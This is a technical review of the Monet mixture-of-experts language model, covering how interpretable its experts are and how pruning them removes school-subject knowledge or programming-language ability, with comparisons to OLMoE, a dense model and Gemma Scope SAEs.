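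The study also found that neurons were cleaner in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts for each token. Mixtral, which uses 25%, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. Monet's place on this scale is unclear because it depends on whether whole experts or half-experts are counted. Even the 102 whole experts active on "County" in the published sample run are only 0.04% of the total. But the weights belong to half-experts, and at the code's default setting eight heads together would use around 40% of each store, a larger fraction than Mixtral uses.

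In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them. Dividing the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts steadily reduced superposition, but error was somewhat higher than in the undivided network. They also show that, in an idealised case, a model could avoid superposition completely with a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features, three of them active at a time, this would take 161,700 experts, fewer than Monet has per layer. But these experts, unlike Monet's, have separate weights, and each represents three features rather than one. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features don't interfere with each other, so a monosemantic expert can still cover several subjects. Even by that standard,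 461 of the 1,000 experts in a larger set of toy models with ordinary random starting weights represented no feature cleanly.

### Whole experts and their tasks

*The Expert Strikes Back* also scored whole experts, which is closer to what Monet claims. Its authors needed a way to tell when an expert matters, and rejected the routing score because a selected expert may still output almost nothing. They multiplied the routing score by the length of the expert's output vector instead:

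activity = gᵢ × ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

Google's Gemini 3 Flash read the 20 passages that most activated each expert, along with the tokens that the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. It then had to use the label to tell ten passages that activated the expert from ten that activated other experts in the same layer. The study covered every expert in 14 layers of three models. Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8, and scores in Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9, compared with 0.67 for a judge that answered yes for every passage.

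They then checked whether an expert influences the output in the way its label suggests. For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote 20 sentences in which the expert should help predict a particular word, such as "room" in "the elephant in the room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to that word in its layer, or at least among the top eight. The top eight is a weak criterion, because OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so every selected expert meets it. The control is more convincing, because the router left the expert out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts.

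Many of the labels describe narrow jobs. One expert in OLMoE handles endings of chemical names, such as "-amine", and another deals with the rules of role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. As further evidence that experts specialise in tasks and not in broad domains, the study notes that the words an expert promotes look more distinctive when the vocabulary is divided into 5,000 clusters than into 10. This is weaker evidence than the labels, because dividing categories more finely tends to raise the statistic the study uses, Jensen–Shannon divergence, for any expert.

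Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured how many different features an expert handles. They trained SAEs with about a million features each on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because the layer adds up its experts' outputs, an active feature's value splits exactly into one part per expert:

feature value = Σ gⱼ (w · Eⱼ(x)) + b

Here w holds the SAE's weights for that feature and b is a constant. Zhuo and colleagues say an expert dominates a feature if it supplies at least 20% of the feature's activation on average. Between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, depending on the layer, and at least 85% had one or two.

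Most features therefore depend mainly on one or two experts, but each expert handles many features. In the middle of the three layers, an expert dominated 9,170 features on average, and these often shared a theme. GPT-5.5 classified 87% of the features sampled from one expert as being about Java programming, compared with 2% of those sampled from the other experts. For three other experts, the main themes were web page code (79%), geometry (78%), and arithmetic and polynomials (59%). The researchers chose these four experts as examples, so their themes may be clearer than most.

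Expert 72 in the same layer has two unrelated themes, and GPT-5.5 labelled it "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". A judge with that label could recognise both kinds of text and give the expert a high F1 score, although it is plainly polysemantic. High label-based scores in *The Expert Strikes Back* therefore show that a sentence can describe what an expert does, but do not establish that it has only one concept. The study does not claim that experts are completely monosemantic.

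If Monet's experts divided a million features equally, each would get about four, far fewer than 9,170. This supports using many small experts. But researchers choose the size of an SAE, so it doesn't measure how much a model has learned, and experts that share halves may not be able to divide features so neatly.

### Meaning in the path

Ye and colleagues, who place meaning in paths instead of single experts, studied some of the same models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. To explain why paths are more precise, they split each token's hidden state into a part that affects the router and a part that doesn't. A router with 128 keys compares the hidden state with only 128 directions, so anything at right angles to all of them has no effect on its choice. The part that affects the router predicted the current layer's top expert 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. The other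 part predicted the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time. Each layer thus sorts tokens by different information, and a sequence of choices narrows down the meaning.

Paths are also more likely than single experts to look consistent simply because each path contains far fewer tokens. A model with 32 experts per layer has 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths through nine layers, and Ye and colleagues sorted about 10 million tokens among them. They compared path-like groups made from the visible and invisible parts, which controls for the number of possible groups, but they did not compare paths with equally small groups of tokens from a single expert.

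The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. An expert can have a recognisable main function and still handle thousands of features, as Zhuo and colleagues found, and the path can then narrow down which of these is relevant. Choosing one of Monet's 262,144 experts is more specific than choosing a path through three layers of 32 experts each, and less specific than choosing a path through four. A Monet expert is therefore more like a short path than like the experts that Ye and colleagues call polysemantic. Like a path, it consists of separate choices, one for each half of the expert.

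### Tests for the released models

Nobody appears to have published any of these measurements on Monet's released models. The chess models were small versions that Yang and colleagues trained themselves. But most of the tests could be run on the released models, and some could resolve questions that the token lists leave open.

Detection scores would be the easiest to obtain for Monet. The code from Park and colleagues gives the routing scores of all 262,144 experts for any text, and the repository for the largest model, MonetLLM's *monet-vd-4.1B-100BT-hf*, includes files of examples for interpretation. Researchers could pick 1,000 experts at random and sample passages from each expert's whole range of activity, as in the MoE-X test. They should calculate activity separately in each of the four layers of a routing group, because the layers have different weights. The judge should also count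 the unrelated themes in each label, to catch experts like number 72.

The chess test won't work on models trained on text or code, but a similar test could work for CodeMonet. A parser, a program that works out the structure of source code, can determine with certainty whether a token belongs to a string, a comment or a function name. Coverage scores could use these facts in place of facts about chess pieces.

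K-sparse probing could compare neurons, half-experts and pairs within the same Monet model. If pairs are the units with single meanings, one pair's routing score should detect a concept better than any single half-expert's score. Each layer has 256 times as many pairs as half-experts, so researchers would have to choose the best pair on one set of tokens and test it on another. Comparing Monet's neurons with those of an ordinary model would be harder, because Park and colleagues didn't release the LLaMA-style models they trained on the same text.

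The method of Ye and colleagues would only partly work on Monet. It could group tokens by path, though a 24-layer Monet makes new routing decisions in only six places. It could not split the hidden state into a part that affects routing and a part that doesn't, at least for a whole router, because the router's 8,192 keys almost certainly span all 2,048 dimensions. The split would still be possible for a single head, whose 1,024 keys span at most half of the dimensions.

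The SAE method would take the most work, since it requires training a new SAE for each layer, but it would test Monet's pairs most directly. In HD, the contribution of expert (i, j) to a feature is

Pᵢⱼ × w · (Vⱼ aᵢ + b²ⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the expert's routing score summed over the heads and aᵢ holds the neurons of bottom piece i. Researchers could average these contributions over many tokens and arrange them in a 512 by 512 table for each feature. If the feature belongs to an expert, one cell should stand out. If a whole row or column stands out instead, the feature belongs to a half-expert, and hundreds of experts share it.

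## Removing a school subject by pruning its experts

Switching experts off tests what they contribute, which token lists can't show. If a group of experts holds Monet's knowledge of chemistry, the model should do worse on chemistry questions without them and about as well as before on everything else. Park and colleagues ran this test on the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark. They sorted the subjects into 14 areas, following a later benchmark called MMLU-Pro, and pruned the experts of one area at a time from the 1.4B model. (Its average score before pruning matches that of the VD version.)

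### Which experts belong to a subject

The selection rule compares an expert's routing scores across the areas. Write rₑ(s) for the average routing score of expert e on questions from area s. The expert belongs to area s if

rₑ(s) ≥ 2 × rₑ(t) for every other area t

For example, a hypothetical expert with an average score of 0.006 in chemistry and at most 0.003 in every other area would count as a chemistry expert. If it scored 0.004 in biology, it would count as a generalist and stay in the model whichever subject the researchers pruned.

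The selection rule prevents the experts of two areas from overlapping, because no active expert can be twice as active in chemistry as in biology and also the reverse. According to the paper, its analyses confirm "mutual exclusivity of knowledge" between groups of experts, but the evidence for that has to come from the scores after pruning, not from the lack of overlap.

The rule can also pick a pair when neither half would qualify on its own. Suppose a head gives one left half-expert 1.5 times as much weight in chemistry as in any other area, and does the same for one right half-expert. If the two choices are otherwise independent, the pair's average score is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as high in chemistry, so the pair qualifies.

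Of the model's 1.57 million experts, 497,857 (32%) belong to some area, and the rest are generalists. An area has 35,561 experts on average, slightly over 2.2% of the total. The mixed category "Other" has the fewest, at 0.7%, and history has by far the most, at 118,407 (7.5%).

History could have a large share even if the model doesn't know a lot of history, because the rule uses only the ratio between areas. An expert active on a handful of tokens counts as much as one the model uses constantly. MMLU's school history questions quote long passages from historical documents, so rarely used experts have more chances to be active only in history. Park and colleagues describe their selection criteria as "basic and minimal" and expect better methods to follow.

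### Switching off a single pair

Pruning expert (i, j) means setting its routing score to zero in every head. The routers can't remove a single expert because they score half-experts, and setting the score of half-expert i to zero would switch off all 512 experts that contain it.

In the toy layer with four experts, experts (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2) had routing scores of 0.30, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.15, and the layer's output was (3.25, 5.85). Expert (1, 2) contributed (1.80, 5.40) of that, so pruning it alone, with the other scores unchanged, leaves (1.45, 0.45). Setting the score of bottom piece 1 to zero instead would also remove expert (1, 1) and leave (0.25, 0.45). Setting the score of top piece 2 to zero would also remove expert (2, 2) and leave (1.30, 0). No choice of half-scores can produce the pruned scores of 0.30, 0, 0.10 and 0.15, because they break the rule that the two products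 of diagonally opposite scores are equal.

The layer therefore needs the full table of pair scores, with a mask M that is zero for pruned pairs and one for the rest:

P′ᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ Σₕ g¹ₕᵢ g²ₕⱼ

Pruning experts this way undoes the reordering that made Monet efficient. One of Monet's designers has confirmed in correspondence that they use this method and that it takes more memory and computation than running the model normally. For each token, the example code from Park and colleagues writes out 8 × 262,144 pair scores, about 2.1 million, whereas the routers produce 8,192 half-scores. At two bytes per score, a text of 1,000 tokens would need 4.2 gigabytes for each routing group. Adding up the heads first would cut this to an eighth. The extra memory is manageable when researchers test the model on short exam questions, but it would be a nuisance in a pruned model that people used.

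Pruning doesn't delete any weights. Chemistry's experts make up 1.9% of all half-expert pairs, so a typical half-expert loses about ten of its 512 pairings and keeps the rest. These tests don't measure whether the pruned knowledge can come back.

### Scores before and after

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets 25% right. The table shows each area's score before and after pruning its own experts, and how much of its margin over 25% it lost. The last column is the average change in the other 13 areas, in percentage points.

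| Area | Experts pruned | Before | After | Margin lost | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.5% | 40.46 | 35.80 | 30% | −0.42 |
| Business | 1.5% | 47.51 | 42.90 | 20% | −0.05 |
| Chemistry | 1.9% | 29.56 | 24.08 | all | −0.28 |
| Computer science | 1.8% | 28.30 | 27.25 | 32% | −0.51 |
| Economics | 1.7% | 31.26 | 28.94 | 37% | −0.08 |
| Engineering | 1.5% | 33.79 | 29.66 | 47% | −0.06 |
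| Health | 4.0% | 38.54 | 35.33 | 24% | +0.04 |
| History | 7.5% | 39.29 | 37.16 | 15% | −0.21 |
| Law | 3.0% | 32.08 | 31.27 | 11% | −0.20 |
| Math | 1.1% | 25.33 | 22.23 | – | +0.03 |
| Other | 0.7% | 37.22 | 36.85 | 3% | −0.02 |
| Philosophy | 1.7% | 37.86 | 36.35 | 12% | −0.24 |
| Physics | 1.4% | 31.30 | 30.09 | 19% | −0.28 |
| Psychology | 1.1% | 39.93 | 37.34 | 17% | −0.21 |

Removing an area's experts lowered its score in every case, by 2.7 points on average. Scores in the other areas barely changed, moving by an average of 0.2 points.

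But most of the knowledge is still there. A simple model of test-taking gives an idea of how much. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so

k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

For biology, k falls from 21% to 14%. The pruned model retains more than two thirds of the biology answers it had learned. In half the areas where the calculation makes sense, the loss is 20% or less.

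Chemistry is the only area that falls to the level of guessing, and it started only 4.6 points above it. Math has to be left out because the model was already guessing before pruning. It had no measurable math knowledge to forget, so the fall from 25.33% to 22.23% can't be forgetting.

Some of the other drops amount to very few questions. Engineering has only 145 questions, and its score fell from 49 correct answers to 43. Economics has more questions, with 114, 238 and 390 in its three subjects according to *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024). Its drop of 2.3 points is about 17 questions if the drop was spread evenly across the three subjects.

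The number of experts pruned is a poor predictor of the size of the drop. History lost four times as many experts as chemistry but less than half as many points. If many history experts respond to names and phrases in the quoted documents, removing them might have little effect on the model's ability to answer the questions.

Multiple-choice scores can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from small versions of Google's Gemma model. They compared their method with RMU, which retrains a model to forget. After RMU, the model chose option A on 62% of the questions, up from 25%. To limit such effects, they tested only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. The original model answered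 44% of the questions correctly in their normal order, but only 13.5% in all 24. Park and colleagues report no such check, and Monet's average score is only 35%, so it probably gets many of its correct answers by luck.

The average side effect is small partly because rises and falls cancel out. Ignoring the signs, pruning one area's experts changes another area's score by slightly more than half a point on average. Some of the larger changes make sense because the subjects overlap. Pruning the chemistry experts lowers biology by 2.4 points, pruning the biology experts lowers health by 1.9, and pruning the physics experts lowers chemistry by 1.7. Others look like noise. Computer science improved in 12 of the 13 runs that pruned a different area, which suggests that its starting score of 28.30% was slightly low by chance. Pruning its own experts lowered its score by about two points, instead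 of one, when measured against its 29.2% average in those 13 runs.

### Choosing and testing on the same questions

Park and colleagues seem to have measured the routing scores on the same MMLU questions they used to test the pruned model. Neither the main text nor the appendix on this experiment describes a separate set of questions for choosing experts.

This could exaggerate the target drops. Suppose a chemistry question mentions caesium, and some expert is active on "caesium" and almost nothing else in the benchmark. The rule would label it a chemistry expert, and removing it might make the model get that question wrong without affecting the rest of its chemistry. With tens of thousands of experts per area and only a few hundred questions in some areas, many such matches are possible. The drop would then measure how well the researchers can disrupt answers to particular questions, which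 is easier than removing a subject.

Choosing the experts on half of the questions and testing on the other half would fix this, as would choosing them on MMLU's separate validation set. The models are public, so anyone with a suitable graphics processor could run either test, but nobody appears to have published the results.

Work on SAEs has generally used separate data to choose features and to test the model. Farrell and colleagues chose features by comparing how often they were active in documents about biological weapons and in ordinary Wikipedia text, then tested the model on exam questions. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) used a similar procedure but took its comparison texts from harmless biology, a harder contrast that filters out features that are simply about biology.

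Another common check is to remove the same number of experts at random. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds extra experts to a mixture-of-experts model and moves hazardous knowledge into them, so that developers can remove it later. Removing those experts lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology by 15.1 points and the MMLU score by 1.0. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen original experts from the same layers, using five random seeds.

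Monet's experiment has no random control, but its 14 pruning runs partly make up for this because each can be compared with the others. Removing 118,407 history experts lowered the chemistry score by 1.0 points, while removing 30,155 chemistry experts lowered it by 5.5, so the drop depends on which experts are removed and not just on how many. The runs can't rule out the caesium problem, because removing experts that match one area's questions would leave the other areas' scores alone in any case.

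### An ordinary mixture of experts and a dense model

Park and colleagues ran the same test on three other models, including OLMoE, a conventional mixture of experts. (Its scores match those of the version trained on 5 trillion tokens, 50 times as much text as Monet.) None of OLMoE's experts met the rule for any area, because the router spread its scores too evenly. This fits the finding in *The Expert Strikes Back* that ordinary experts are not specialists in broad domains such as biology. Wang, Bhagia and Min report in *EMO* that an ordinary mixture of experts performs much worse when it may use only a subset of its experts chosen for one domain.

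Because this model had no specialists to remove, Park and colleagues switched off the expert that was most often the top choice for each area. The targeted area lost 4.9 points on average, more than in Monet, but the other areas also lost an average of 2.2 points. Removing the math expert lowered the physics score by 8 points, three times as much as removing the physics expert did. Only removing the computer science expert gave a clean result, with the score in that area falling from 39.5% to 30.0% while the other areas lost only 0.4 points.

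In the dense model with 1.3 billion parameters, Park and colleagues suppressed single neurons in the feedforward layers. Scores fell by an average of 2.2 points in the target subject and 1.1 points in the others. Suppressing the history neurons lowered scores in nearly every subject. Biology fell by 8 points, compared with 5 when they suppressed the biology neurons. Suppressing the neurons for engineering or math raised that subject's score.

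On average, the rule counted 6% of the dense model's neurons as specialised in each area, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts. That would mean that 84% of the neurons specialise in some school subject, compared with 32% of the experts. Park and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects entangled features, but a likelier reason is that the rule suits neurons badly. The dense model's activation function, GELU, can produce negative values, so a neuron's average activation may be close to zero, and then "twice as high" means very little. Many of the neurons it counted may have had no real connection to the area.

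The difference also makes the comparison uneven. The dense model lost almost three times as large a share of its units as Monet did, so more side effects were to be expected. The paper doesn't report the share removed from OLMoE or Gemma Scope. A fair comparison would prune each model by several amounts and compare the side effects at equal drops in the target subject. Farrell and colleagues did something similar when they compared SAEs with RMU, varying both the number of features and the strength of the change.

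### Why Gemma Scope did so badly

The third comparison matters most for Monet's purpose, because SAEs are the main alternative for finding and removing knowledge in a model. Park and colleagues used Gemma 2, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, with Gemma Scope SAEs that have 262,000 features. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE reconstructions and suppressed the features of one area at a time. Their chart shows large losses in nearly every area, whichever one they targeted. The targeted area lost 4.2 points on average and the mean side effect was 4.0 points, so the method appears to fail completely at separating subjects.

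The full results contain another column that changes the picture. It gives the scores with the SAEs inserted and no features suppressed.

| Gemma 2 | Average over 14 areas | Targeted area |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.4 | – |
| SAEs inserted, nothing suppressed | 39.5 | – |
| Further change from suppressing an area's features | −0.05 in other areas | −0.27 |

Inserting the SAEs lowers the score by 3.91 points before any features are suppressed. Suppressing an area's features then lowers that area's score by only another 0.27 points, and in five of the 14 areas the score rises. Biology, for example, goes from 49.14% to 49.33% without its biology features. The experiment therefore measured almost nothing but reconstruction error. Park and colleagues attribute the broad losses to incomplete reconstruction, but readers of their chart could easily conclude that SAE features mix the subjects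 together.

Reconstruction error lowered scores even more on the eight general benchmarks, where the researchers used SAEs with 65,000 features. Gemma 2's average score fell from 0.571 to 0.473 with SAEs that reconstruct the output of the feedforward layers, and to 0.337 with SAEs that reconstruct the hidden state between layers. With the second kind, the model's scores were close to chance on most of the benchmarks.

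These losses are real, but researchers don't have to accept them. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* writes a model's activations h as a sum of features plus whatever the SAE fails to capture:

h = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + ε

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and ε is the error. Running the model on the reconstruction means throwing ε away. One can just as well keep it and subtract only the unwanted feature:

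h′ = h − zᵢ dᵢ

If there is nothing to subtract, h′ equals h and the model behaves as before. If Park and colleagues had done this, the 3.91-point loss would have disappeared. The side effects might have been as small as Monet's, but the drop on the target subject would probably have been tiny too.

Adding the error back doesn't settle the matter entirely in favour of SAEs. Whatever the model knows about chemistry in ε stays in the model, and no SAE feature can reach it. In Monet, by contrast, the entire output of the feedforward layers comes from experts that researchers can switch off, so nothing comparable is left over. (The attention steps are out of reach in both cases.)

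The tiny target drop also has a likely explanation. Farrell and colleagues found that setting SAE features to zero hardly removes any knowledge, and that removing it requires negative values. With a feature for evolution and natural selection set to zero, the model still answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly with a probability above 99%. At about −20, it gave a wrong answer with equally high probability, and its scores on unrelated MMLU subjects didn't drop until the value went below −30. Setting 10 to 20 features to negative values removed a significant part of the hazardous biology knowledge from Gemma 2, though with similar or larger side effects than RMU. Park and colleagues don't specify how they suppressed features. If they set them to zero, they tested SAEs in their least effective form.

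### Selectivity and depth

The table below compares the four models. For Gemma Scope, the baseline is the model with the SAEs already in place. The last column counts the areas whose score fell more in the run that targeted them than in any of the other 13 runs. If the choice of target made no difference, we would expect a count of about one per model.

| Model | Mean target drop | Margin over chance lost | Mean side effect | Areas hurt most by their own run |
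|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 2.7 | 26% | 0.2 | 13 of 14 |
| OLMoE | 4.9 | 27% | 2.2 | 6 of 14 |
| Dense model | 2.2 | 21% | 1.1 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemma 2 with SAEs | 0.3 | 2% | 0.05 | 2 of 14 |

Monet is clearly the most selective. The only area that its own run didn't hurt most is "Other", which is a mix of subjects. The number of areas hurt most by their own run is stronger evidence than the average side effect, because a few lucky scores can't produce it and it doesn't depend much on how many experts each area lost. Choosing experts on the test questions may have inflated this number, but the other models could have benefited in the same way.

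Pruning takes away about a quarter of Monet's margin over chance in the target subject, roughly the same as in OLMoE and only slightly more than in the dense model, so Monet isn't better at removing a subject thoroughly. The knowledge behind the remaining three quarters could be in generalist experts, in the attention steps, or in experts that favour the subject by a factor of 1.5, which is below the factor of 2 required for pruning. Lowering the required factor to 1.5 would prune more experts and show how much further the target score can fall before scores on other subjects drop, but the paper reports only one setting for school subjects.

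Park and colleagues also measure side effects only on other MMLU areas. To support the claim that pruning a subject leaves general performance intact, they would need at least to test the pruned model on the eight benchmarks they used elsewhere or measure how well it predicts ordinary text.

Although the drops in performance are shallow, their selectivity is good evidence that Monet's experts divide knowledge along recognisable lines, even if other parts of the model also store knowledge of each subject. But pruning is not much of a safeguard for a developer who wants a model to be unable to help with dangerous chemistry, since Monet kept most of its biology knowledge after losing 39,551 biology experts.

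## Removing a programming language by pruning its experts

The "languages" that Park and colleagues say Monet can remove are programming languages. They pruned the experts for Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Lua and PHP, one language at a time, and measured how well the model could still program in all six. The drops were much larger than for school subjects, and the model almost lost the ability to program in three of the languages.

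This experiment used CodeMonet, the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet trained on code. Its 100 billion training tokens came from StarCoderData, the code dataset used to train an earlier model, StarCoder.

### A hundred attempts at each problem

The test problems originate from HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python exercises that Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each prompt contains the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, usually with examples. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the result on about eight tests. A solution counts only if it passes all of them.

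In *MultiPL-E*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) translated 161 of these exercises into 18 other languages. They translated each function's first line, the technical terms in the description and the tests, but not the solutions, which the model has to write. The problems are therefore nearly the same in all six languages of the Monet experiment.

Park and colleagues report pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts solves a problem, averaged over all problems. They generated 200 attempts per problem and estimated the score with a formula from Chen and colleagues:

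pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number of correct ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. If a model makes four attempts, one of them correct, and k is 2, then three of the six possible pairs miss the correct attempt, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. One correct attempt out of 200 gives a pass@100 of 0.5, and two give 0.75. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the attempts are independent.

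A pass@100 near zero is strong evidence of damage, because the model fails even with 100 tries. But it can miss a lot of damage on problems the model is good at. If 100 of the 200 attempts were correct before pruning and only 10 afterwards, the success rate per attempt would fall from 50% to 5%, while pass@100 would fall from 1.000 to 0.999. The side effects on other languages could be worse than they appear from pass@100. The same 200 attempts would give pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, but Park and colleagues don't report it.

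### Scores before and after

The researchers chose each language's experts with the same kind of rule they used for school subjects, which picks experts whose routing scores are skewed towards one language. The table shows pass@100 in percent, and the last column gives the average change in the other five languages, in percentage points.

| Language | Experts pruned | Before | After | Share of score lost | Change elsewhere |
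|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57,162 (3.6%) | 31.64 | 1.06 | 97% | −1.1 |
| PHP | 53,336 (3.4%) | 28.17 | 1.55 | 94% | −1.1 |
| Lua | 48,621 (3.1%) | 16.97 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.6 |
| Java | 81,945 (5.2%) | 28.74 | 8.37 | 71% | −1.8 |
| C++ | 64,619 (4.1%) | 27.39 | 12.19 | 55% | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 175,082 (11.1%) | 30.40 | 21.33 | 30% | −1.4 |

Pruning Python's experts left it with a score equivalent to fewer than two solved problems. On average, a language lost 73% of its score, whereas a school subject lost about a quarter of its margin over guessing. Every language lost far more when its own experts were pruned than when those of any of the other five were.

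CodeMonet wasn't very good at programming even before pruning. A version of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code model, with only 300 million parameters scored 36% on the Python problems. Chen and colleagues trained it on as many tokens as CodeMonet, but all of them were Python, while CodeMonet's covered about 86 languages.

The side effects are small but probably real. Of the 30 score changes in untargeted languages, 26 are losses. The largest loss was in Python, whose score fell by 5.3 points, or a sixth, when the Java experts were pruned. Pruning the Python experts raised the Java score by 0.6 points, which is about one problem and could easily be chance.

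The average target drop, 19.6 points, is about 15 times the average side effect of 1.3 points. The ratio for school subjects was also about 15. By this measure, pruning caused much larger target drops for programming languages but wasn't any more selective.

### Why JavaScript kept most of its score

JavaScript had three times as many experts pruned as Python but kept 70% of its score. Similarly, history had the most experts pruned of any school subject, but its score dropped only modestly. Park and colleagues don't explain the JavaScript result, and the explanations below are untested.

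Many of the JavaScript experts may deal with web pages. Expert 77,636, for example, responds to commands that read a property of a page element, and the top tokens of expert 40,263 come from touch-screen events, script tags, vector graphics and web development tools. The benchmark's problems are about numbers, strings and lists, so losing these experts might hardly affect the score.

The model may also be able to write simple JavaScript with experts that it uses for other languages. Short functions look similar in JavaScript, Java and C++, which all put blocks of code in curly brackets. An expert for this shared syntax would be active in several languages, so the selection rule would leave it in the model. Some evidence suggests that models carry skills over between similar languages. Cassano and colleagues found that CodeGen, another code model, did well on TypeScript even though its final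 round of training didn't include TypeScript. They attribute this to the language's similarity to JavaScript, which it extends.

Shared syntax would also fit the rest of the table. The three languages that lost over 90% of their scores all have distinctive syntax that appears in almost every function. Python marks blocks by indentation, Lua closes them with the word "end", and PHP puts a dollar sign before every variable.

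It is less clear why JavaScript has so many experts. The amount of code in each language doesn't seem to be the main reason, because Lua has almost as many experts as PHP, although Cassano and colleagues put Lua at 0.2% of GitHub activity and PHP at 5.3%. Part of the reason could be that TypeScript wasn't one of the six languages, so an expert for features it shares with JavaScript would probably have counted as a JavaScript expert. If so, pruning the JavaScript experts should make the model worse at TypeScript too, which MultiPL-E could measure. The example files in MonetLLM's *codemonet-vd-1.4B-100BT-hf* might also help show what a random sample of the JavaScript experts responds to.

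### What the pruned model writes

Park and colleagues show CodeMonet's answers to three Python problems before and after pruning the Python experts. All three answers from before pruning are sensible Python.

One problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The original answer compares every pair. The pruned model instead writes a shell script (a list of commands for the operating system) that starts a database and a web server.

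Another prompt asks for a function called "strlen" that returns the length of a string. The original answer is a single line. The pruned model starts a C program that applies "strlen" to the two examples from the prompt, perhaps because C has a standard function with that name. But the program isn't valid C, because it has the wrong quotation marks around a string and one line lacks a semicolon.

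In the third problem, the function should compute a kind of checksum and return nothing for an empty string. The pruned model adds another example in Python's format, with a result that contradicts the description, and then writes a Google copyright notice.

### Lost knowledge or a lost cue

Pruning may remove the model's knowledge of Python, including loop syntax and the names of built-in functions. Or it may leave that knowledge intact but stop a Python prompt from triggering Python output. The benchmark score would collapse in either case.

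The model can clearly still work out solutions. Without its Python experts, it solves 29% of nearly the same problems in JavaScript, compared with 30% before.

Pruning could plausibly have removed a cue to which language the model should write, since the prompts never name it. Cassano and colleagues note that a model has to infer the language from the syntax of the function's first line, the terms in the description and the format of the examples. If this inference failed, one would expect the model to switch to something else, such as shell commands or C. Some of CodeMonet's Python experts may also help to identify the language. Of the 23 top tokens listed for expert 32,766, 22 are the word "from", and 18 of those are the first word of a file. A file that begins with "from" is very likely to be Python, so pruning this expert could remove a useful cue.

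Other evidence suggests that the model still registers the language. The shell script prints "Starting Python and Postgres..." and launches Flask, a Python web framework. A commenter on the LessWrong post *research log monet peer sparse experts*, who has trained other mixtures of experts, reports that long-lasting information such as the language tends to stay in the hidden state, while experts pick out more abstract functions. If Monet works the same way, pruning would leave the information about the language in place and remove the experts that act on it. But this is an informal remark about different models, and the commenter may have meant human languages.

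If the model had lost only the cue, it should also solve some of the Python problems correctly in another language. None of the three printed answers does this, but they are a small sample of more than 30,000 attempts.

A few tests could separate the two explanations:

- Sort the failed attempts by type. MultiPL-E's testing program already labels syntax errors. Valid Python that gives wrong results would suggest lost knowledge, while fluent code in other languages would suggest a lost cue.
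- Strengthen the cue, for example by naming the language and supplying the first few lines of a correct solution. The original model needs the same help for comparison, because a partial solution makes any problem easier. If the pruned model then catches up with the original, it has kept its knowledge of Python.
- Feed the pruned model complete, correct solutions and record the probability that it gives to each token. With a lost cue, its predictions should be poor at the start and improve as more Python appears. With lost knowledge, they should stay poor on details specific to Python, such as the names of its functions.

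Looking for correct solutions in other languages would require new attempts with different settings. Chen and colleagues stopped each attempt when a new line began with certain strings, including "if" and "#", because these usually mean a Python function has ended. The same rule could cut off a shell script before it was complete. CodeMonet is public, so other researchers could run all of these tests.

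### Why languages come out cleaner than school subjects

Programming languages are easier for a router to tell apart than school subjects, because almost every line of a program shows which language it is in, often through punctuation alone. A chemistry question consists largely of ordinary English words that also appear in questions about biology or law.

Using the same problems in every language also avoids a weakness of the school-subject experiment, where an expert could be selected for responding to a word that happened to occur in only one subject's questions. An expert that responds to a problem's topic should be about equally active in all six languages, so the selection rule would not pick it.

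But the two benchmarks also respond differently to the same amount of damage. Random guessing scores 25% on multiple-choice questions, while random code almost never passes the tests, and a single wrong token can make a program fail. Suppose a solution has 50 tokens, each with only one correct choice. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time writes a correct program in 61% of attempts. At 80% per token, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so its pass@100 is close to zero. The fall in Python from 31.64 to 1.06 could therefore come from much less than a 97% loss of knowledge. Measuring how well the pruned model predicts ordinary Python files would show how much it has lost.

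These advantages would help other designs too. Park and colleagues tested an ordinary model and a conventional mixture of experts when removing school subjects, but not when removing programming languages. *The Expert Strikes Back* found clean neurons inside conventional experts, so removing a programming language might work in those models too. The CodeMonet results show that pruning can almost eliminate a model's working ability in some languages with little loss in the others, but they don't show that this requires 262,144 experts per layer.

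## Removing toxic speech by pruning correlated experts

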